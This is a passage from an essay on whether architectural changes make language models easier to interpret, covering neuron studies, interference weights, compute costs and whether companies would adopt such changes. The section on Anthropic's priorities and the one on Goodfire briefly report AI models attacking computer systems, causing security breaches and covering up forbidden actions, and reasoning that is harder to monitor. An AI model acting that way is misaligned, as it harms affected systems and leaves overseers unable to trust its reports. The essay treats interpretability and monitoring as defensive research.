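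A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

A neuron can meet this definition even if it fires for five unrelated reasons, as long as it always promotes the same concept. An analyst who wants to predict when the model will mention John still has to find all five. The 1% figure therefore doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, although the two results point in the same direction.

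Unmodified neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had been trained further. A substitution has to improve on these results.

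### The InceptionV1 retraining

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the model size and training data the same but retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements that developers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. Afterward, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the original architecture had overloaded its later layers, and that weak tools had made those layers look even harder to interpret.

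The result is a counterexample to the assumption that making a model more analyzable must reduce its performance. If superposition had caused neurons to mix unrelated concepts, making each neuron represent fewer features should have reduced the network's capacity. Instead, changes meant to improve learning made the neurons readable. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger model had several for different kinds, but they still did not mix unrelated concepts.

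The implications for language models are less clear. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into about 1,000 categories, while a language model needs far more features, many of which it rarely uses. The argument that superposition saves capacity is strongest for rare features. InceptionV1 also has no attention layers. The experiment shows that poor architecture can make neurons look polysemantic, but testing whether this happens in language models requires experiments on them. The audits of Qwen3-32B are more direct evidence, though less dramatic because nobody has compared the model with a retrained version.

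Other image models have given different results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image model from 2012, with its principal components, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components. This could mean that AlexNet spreads its features over many neurons, or that it has flaws like those of the original InceptionV1. Retraining AlexNet with modern improvements would help distinguish these possibilities.

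### Interference weights

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the connections between neurons could still be hard to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model has no normalization layers, so they could multiply its matrices together to get a fixed weight, which they call a *virtual weight*, for the effect of any token on any logit.

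The table of direct effects from 4,096 tokens on 4,096 logits has about 16.8 million entries, called virtual weights. The residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so two matrices with a total of 2.1 million numbers have to produce the whole table. The model cannot set each virtual weight separately, and getting the important ones right leaves others with values that serve no purpose. A virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions is called an *interference weight*.

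The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. An analyst who read the weights in order of size would start with a connection that can only make the predictions worse.

To find connections that matter, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's *effectiveness*, which estimates how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities:

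$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here *a* lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, *p* lists the predicted probabilities, and the average runs over many texts. A large weight can have almost no effect. If a weight adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, its effectiveness in that context is about 0.00001 nats, compared with about 0.1 nats if it adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30%. The researchers also measured *helpfulness*, the change in loss when they removed a weight. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

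To cover the MLP layer, Turner and colleagues replaced its neurons with transcoder features, which brought the number of virtual weights to about 331 million. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but that still leaves tens of millions of weights for a one-layer model. When they kept only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance dropped severely. They suspect that a better way of ranking these weights would not help much, and that analysts need different units to describe the model.

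A residual stream with 256 dimensions is unusually narrow, and the model's loss was still falling when training ended, so larger and better-trained models may have less interference. However, the direct path from tokens to logits contains no learned features, so a flawed transcoder cannot explain the "utions" weight.

These results are compatible with clean neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition in both places would produce too much noise. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components and found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Linsefors gives reasons to expect little superposition in the neurons of typical models but does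 not measure how much they contain.

### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. A group that writes as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, they found how many neurons it has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

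| Family of dense models | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These neuron counts are hundreds of times larger than Arora and colleagues' 200 because they cover the model's predictions in general, not one choice between two verb forms. Explaining a particular behavior may take few neurons, but a complete account of a single token gets longer as models grow.

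The group also questions how far the 92.2% applies to all of Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that runs on every token. If that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, part of the neurons' apparent selectivity seemed to come from the router, which sends tokens to experts. A neuron looks selective if it receives only similar tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

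The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is partly meant to anticipate unexpected behavior, and proposes testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description of a neuron that fits ordinary web text might fail on all of these, which are the cases where an auditor most needs it.

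Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, says the work is interesting but doesn't significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that over 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because identifying a neuron's main function explains little about how thousands of neurons produce an answer together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

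### Which substitutions keep their purpose

If most standard neurons already have one main role, the case for softmax linear units weakens the most, because they were designed mainly to produce such neurons. They may even make models harder to analyze, since they seem to move features into weak activity, which is what analysts understand least in standard models. The same objection applies to any other activation function that developers choose only to make neurons easier to name.

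ReLU is still useful for a narrower purpose, because its exact zeros matter for explaining a layer completely but hardly matter for identifying a neuron's main function.

Weight-sparse training was meant to produce both cleaner neurons and fewer connections. Only the case for fewer connections is still strong, and the evidence on interference weights supports it. There is also still a reason to use bilinear layers, because an analyst can study their weights without choosing a dataset, while the studies of standard neurons all depend on one. But bilinear layers still pass information through a narrow residual stream, so some of their large coefficients may be interference.

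The findings about neurons hardly affect the case for entmax. Arora and colleagues treat the attention weights as given, and an analyst with a clear description of every neuron still would not know which tokens a head can safely leave out.

Removing LayerNorm is also still useful, and may become more so as neurons become easier to read. With a constant divisor, an analyst can add up the neurons' direct contributions to a logit exactly, and any path between components with no other nonlinearity becomes a fixed product of matrices, as in Turner and colleagues' model. The benefit for finding circuits is less certain, because Arora and colleagues found a faithful circuit in a model with RMSNorm by holding its divisors fixed. This approximation is therefore sometimes good enough for choosing which neurons to study.

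## Whether AI companies would adopt such changes

Analysts can already learn a fair amount from standard models, so a company would weigh the drawbacks of a substitution against only the extra understanding it brings. Companies have changed their models' components many times, but the reasons they gave were performance, cost and stability. A company might accept a substitution that needs 5% more compute if the benefit were clear, but 30% more would be much harder to justify. Interpretability teams at the largest companies have also been moving toward work with quicker results. Substitutions may be more useful in converted copies, small research models and specialized products, though each has a weakness.

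### The price of a compute penalty

Companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that the model's final run cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and leaving out earlier experiments. At that rate, if a modified model needed 5% more training compute than an equally well-tuned standard model to reach the same loss, the run would cost about $280,000 more. If it needed 30% more, the run would cost about $1.7 million more.

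The largest companies now spend far more. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Because the $10 billion covers the whole company rather than a single training run, the table also includes a hypothetical $1 billion training run.

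| | 5% penalty | 30% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's final run ($5.6 million) | $0.28 million | $1.7 million |
| Hypothetical $1 billion run | $50 million | $300 million |
| Anthropic's quarterly spending (about $10 billion) | $500 million | $3 billion |
| Delay, if compute quadruples every year | 13 days | 10 weeks |
| Equivalent loss gap at 1.5 billion parameters | 0.005 nats | 0.030 nats |
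| Equivalent loss gap at 50 billion parameters | 0.0015 nats | 0.008 nats |

The third row is an upper limit, because Anthropic would pay that much only if the penalty applied to all of its computing, including experiments and answers to customers.

The delay may matter more to a company than the money. If its compute grows fourfold each year, a company with a penalty of *p* reaches any given capability later by

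$$t=\frac{\ln(1+p)}{\ln 4}\ \text{years}$$

The 100-fold to 1,000-fold penalty of weight-sparse training would mean a delay of 3.3 to 5 years. This estimate assumes that training compute grows as fast as Anthropic's spending, which is only a rough guide to compute growth.

The last two rows use Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In Narang and colleagues' small models, two runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended about 0.007 nats apart. Larger models may vary less, but a company could hardly detect a 5% penalty by training one large model of each kind. It would have to train many smaller models and extrapolate. It might then reject a substitution that has no penalty, or accept one whose penalty is larger than estimated.

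Penalties also accumulate, because an analyst would like to replace the activation function, softmax attention and normalization together. If each replacement carried a 5% compute penalty and the penalties multiplied, the model would need 16% more compute. At 30% each, it would need 2.2 times the original compute.

### Serving costs, code and failed runs

A company pays to train a model once, but it pays to serve the model for every token processed. Serving a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. Serving therefore uses more compute in total once the model has processed more than about three times as many tokens for customers as it was trained on.

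If a substitution raised a model's loss by 0.03 nats, a company could make up for it with a larger model or more training text. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply that this would take either 34% more parameters or 32% more text. Both options add about a third to the training compute, but the larger model also needs 34% more compute for every token it serves. A company with enough text would therefore keep the model the same size and train it on more text.

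A substitution that speeds up serving could eventually save more compute than it adds in training. If it increases training compute by 30% but cuts serving compute by 10%, the company breaks even after serving nine times as many tokens as the model was trained on. Entmax attention on very long texts is a candidate, because it can skip most of the stored tokens. Removing LayerNorm is a weaker candidate, because the speedup probably shrinks in large models.

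Some substitutions are easier to implement than others. ReLU needs no new code, and a company that has removed LayerNorm can merge what remains into the neighboring weights. Entmax needs special GPU code, which someone has to update for each new generation of chips. Softmax linear units (SoLU) cause a small slowdown, but Elhage and colleagues noted that a developer could avoid it by training with the equivalent exponential activation and switching to SoLU afterward. Scattered sparse weights have no similar workaround, and current chips handle them poorly.

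A component that works in small models may make a larger run fail, as one of Zhao and colleagues' modifications did at 3 billion parameters. If a new component adds a 10% chance of losing half of a $1 billion run, the expected loss is $50 million, the same as the cost of a 5% compute penalty. A company can avoid most of this risk by converting a finished model, because it still has the original if the conversion fails.

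### The benefit a company could expect

The benefit is harder to estimate. A company might want to catch misbehavior while a model is running, or find out afterward what caused it. It can already do some of this with standard models. Shone and Dunlap used ordinary neurons as detectors without extra training or labels. They also compared the neurons of further-trained models with those of the originals, and found that most methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it.

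Ordinary architectural improvements may also make language models more readable without companies aiming for it, as they did for Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1. In that case, an analyst's best choice could be to wait for the next standard architecture.

Most studies of substitutions measured properties such as how well people could describe a neuron or how small a circuit was. An experiment would be more persuasive to a company if researchers planted the same hidden behaviors in a standard model and a modified one, then gave auditors equal time with each. If the auditors found many more of the behaviors in the modified model, the company could weigh that result directly against the compute penalty.

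### What developers have said

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that persuading companies to spend millions of dollars more for an equivalent model "seems like a tough sell", even if interpretability improved dramatically. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-authored the paper, so the remark probably reflects some knowledge of how such a company makes decisions. They thought a minor loss of performance might be worth accepting for a major gain in interpretability, but noted that interpretability is trivial to achieve if any loss is acceptable, since one could replace the network with a linear regression.

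The researcher who trained the 500-million-parameter tensor transformers doubts that companies would accept a 50% penalty at the frontier, which by the estimate above would delay them by about three and a half months. The researcher considers interpreting such models more urgent than measuring how well they scale, because only about four or five people work on them full time. The researcher also warns that training a model specifically to be easy to interpret would reduce its capability more than the architecture alone does.

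OpenAI presents its weight-sparse models as a complement to the analysis of dense models, which it calls "fundamentally more efficient to deploy". It hopes to list the circuit patterns that recur in capable sparse models and use the list to decide where to look in frontier models. But OpenAI does not rule out production use, and suggests that more efficient ways of training interpretable models might be easier to put into production than sparse training is now.

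These are researchers' expectations about what companies would accept, not company policies. The researchers agree that a large loss of capability would prevent adoption at the frontier.

### Why companies changed components before

Companies have repeatedly gone to the trouble of changing an architecture when they expected a better or cheaper model. Meta's first LLaMA models used SwiGLU instead of ReLU. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives improved performance as the reason and cites Shazeer's experiments. Shazeer could not explain why gating helped, so Meta's choice shows that a company will adopt a component nobody understands if it lowers the loss. The LLaMA models also normalize the input of each layer instead of its output, which makes training more stable according to the paper.

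DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to its report, DeepSeek chose this design to lower the cost of training. As a side effect, an analyst has fewer neurons to examine for each token, but also has to explain how the model routes the token to experts.

Sparse attention is the closest parallel to a substitution. In *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), DeepSeek describes how it changed the attention of a model it had already trained:

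1. A small scoring network, the *indexer*, rates every earlier token. It uses ReLU because this is fast.
2. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest ratings.
3. Ordinary softmax attention runs over those tokens only.

DeepSeek did this to make long texts cheaper to process, and it cut the price of access to its models by more than half when it released the new model. The conversion used about 946 billion tokens, equal to 6% of the 14.8 trillion used in DeepSeek-V3's original training.

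Every token outside the selected set gets a weight of exactly zero, so an analyst can list the tokens that could have mattered, much as with entmax. The list is less useful than entmax's because it can contain 2,048 tokens, nearly all with some weight, and in shorter texts it contains every token. The analyst also has to explain why the indexer chose those tokens. Still, a company converted part of a large production model into a form that is easier to analyze, although that was not its goal.

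Neither these reports nor NVIDIA's reports on its models with squared ReLU give interpretability as a reason. Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B mainly to be interpretable, but it is a separate product, not a change to a leading company's main model. Researchers who want a company to adopt a substitution may therefore have the best chance with entmax or squared ReLU, which they can also promote as faster.

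### Growing demand for tools that work on existing models

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term plan to break models down into understandable components and explain how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of studying model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

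Lindsey gives several reasons. One is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

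Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems it considers critical for making advanced AI go well, and to measuring progress by experiment.

These changes probably make it harder to win support for a new architecture. Developers would have to test it at several sizes and then train a full-scale model, which could easily take longer than 18 months. Conversion fits the schedule better. But the problems Lindsey describes make it more useful to understand what happens inside a model. If a substitution made monitoring much more reliable, a company might accept a larger loss of capability than it would have a few years ago.

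OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, suggest that a leading developer already considers interpretability worth a great deal of money. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays the report that Goodfire turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable if it was not acquired. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,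 is doubtful about how independent Goodfire's present role is.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will assess OpenAI's models from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. Their findings go primarily to OpenAI's researchers, which is why Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

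OpenAI might not accept a 30% penalty on a $1 billion training run, even though an acquisition price of more than $5 billion is several times the extra cost. An acquisition brings staff and tools that a company can use on its existing models, while replacing components delays the next model and may not help. Cammarata's argument that standard networks are already readable also gives Altman a reason to invest in analysis and leave the architecture alone.

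### Converting a copy for study

A company could keep its standard model in production and convert a copy for its analysts. Customers would never use the copy, so its slower speed or higher loss would hardly matter. Conversion can also require little training, as with entmax, which needed only about 2% of the original amount.

The main objection is that the copy may compute its answers differently from the deployed model. Draye and colleagues' sparse training changed which attention heads mattered most in GPT-2, and removing LayerNorm disabled the neurons that had controlled the model's confidence. A similar average loss does not rule out such differences, and an auditor often cares about rare behavior that barely affects the average.

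Analysts can reduce the problem by using the copy only to form hypotheses. They would proceed as follows:

1. Compare the two models' predicted probabilities token by token, especially on the prompts under investigation.
2. Find the components that seem to produce the behavior in the copy.
3. Change the corresponding components in the deployed model and check whether its behavior changes as predicted.

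The last step catches false explanations but not missing ones, because if the conversion removed a mechanism, nothing in the copy would lead the analyst to look for it.

The conversions described earlier mostly used models trained only to predict text, but companies train their deployed models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Converting a deployed model with ordinary web text could weaken the behavior under study. Training the converted copy to imitate the deployed model's answers would probably work better, but this training would still cover only the situations in its prompts.

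A company could avoid the objection by deploying the converted model itself, as DeepSeek did with sparse attention. It would then have to accept the loss of capability and repeat its safety tests on the new model.

### A modified small model as a research subject

Researchers can also train a small model that no company would sell and use it to learn what to look for in larger ones. OpenAI hopes to use its sparse models this way. A capability penalty matters little here, unless it prevents the model from showing the behavior researchers want to study. The runs can also be cheap. All the experiments with 500-million-parameter tensor transformers cost about $500 in GPU time.

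Research on interference weights shows how a small model can help researchers test a suspicion about a large one. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, went unused across millions of tokens because the connected features were never active together. They suspected that these connections were by-products of superposition but had no further evidence. Turner and colleagues then trained their one-layer transformer, in which they could identify particular interference weights and measure how each affected the model's predictions.

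The main objection is that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. The benefit of softmax linear units was clear up to 40 layers but much smaller at 64. Elhage and colleagues took this as a reason to test interpretability ideas on frontier models. Some of the behavior that companies most want to explain, such as an agent covering up its actions, also requires abilities that small models lack.

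Modifying the architecture adds another difference between the model researchers study and the one a company sells. If researchers find a neat circuit in a sparse model, they don't know whether a dense model uses the same algorithm, a more tangled version of it or something else. They need to look for the circuit in the dense model before relying on the finding, as Gao and colleagues began to do with their bridges.

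### Selling smaller models where reliability matters

The tensor-transformer researcher proposes a third route, based on how serious a mistake would be. A model that often gets mathematical proofs wrong is still useful if a computer can check them, because the user can discard the bad attempts. But a self-driving car's mistake can cause a crash, which can't be undone. For uses like driving, a company could train a smaller tensor transformer for one task, or train it to imitate a larger standard model. The researcher thinks such products could make enough money to draw investment away from less reliable general-purpose AI.

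A full explanation would be valuable to these buyers, because testing alone is a slow way to establish reliability. If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. An engineer who understood the whole mechanism might rule out some failures without testing for them.

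The main objection is that nobody can yet fully explain a language model, so a seller cannot offer the benefit meant to justify the lower capability. The researcher assumes that people will learn to interpret tensor transformers fully, and considers this likely but debatable. Until then, buyers would probably prefer a standard model that makes fewer mistakes in tests.

Even a complete explanation of a model would not make it reliable by itself. If the explanation showed that the model relies on a crude rule that fails in fog, for example, the developer would still have to fix the model. The first customers are likely to be those with a narrow task and a model small enough to analyze thoroughly. For them, 30% more compute would add $3,000 to a $10,000 training run, which could be less than a few days of testing would cost.
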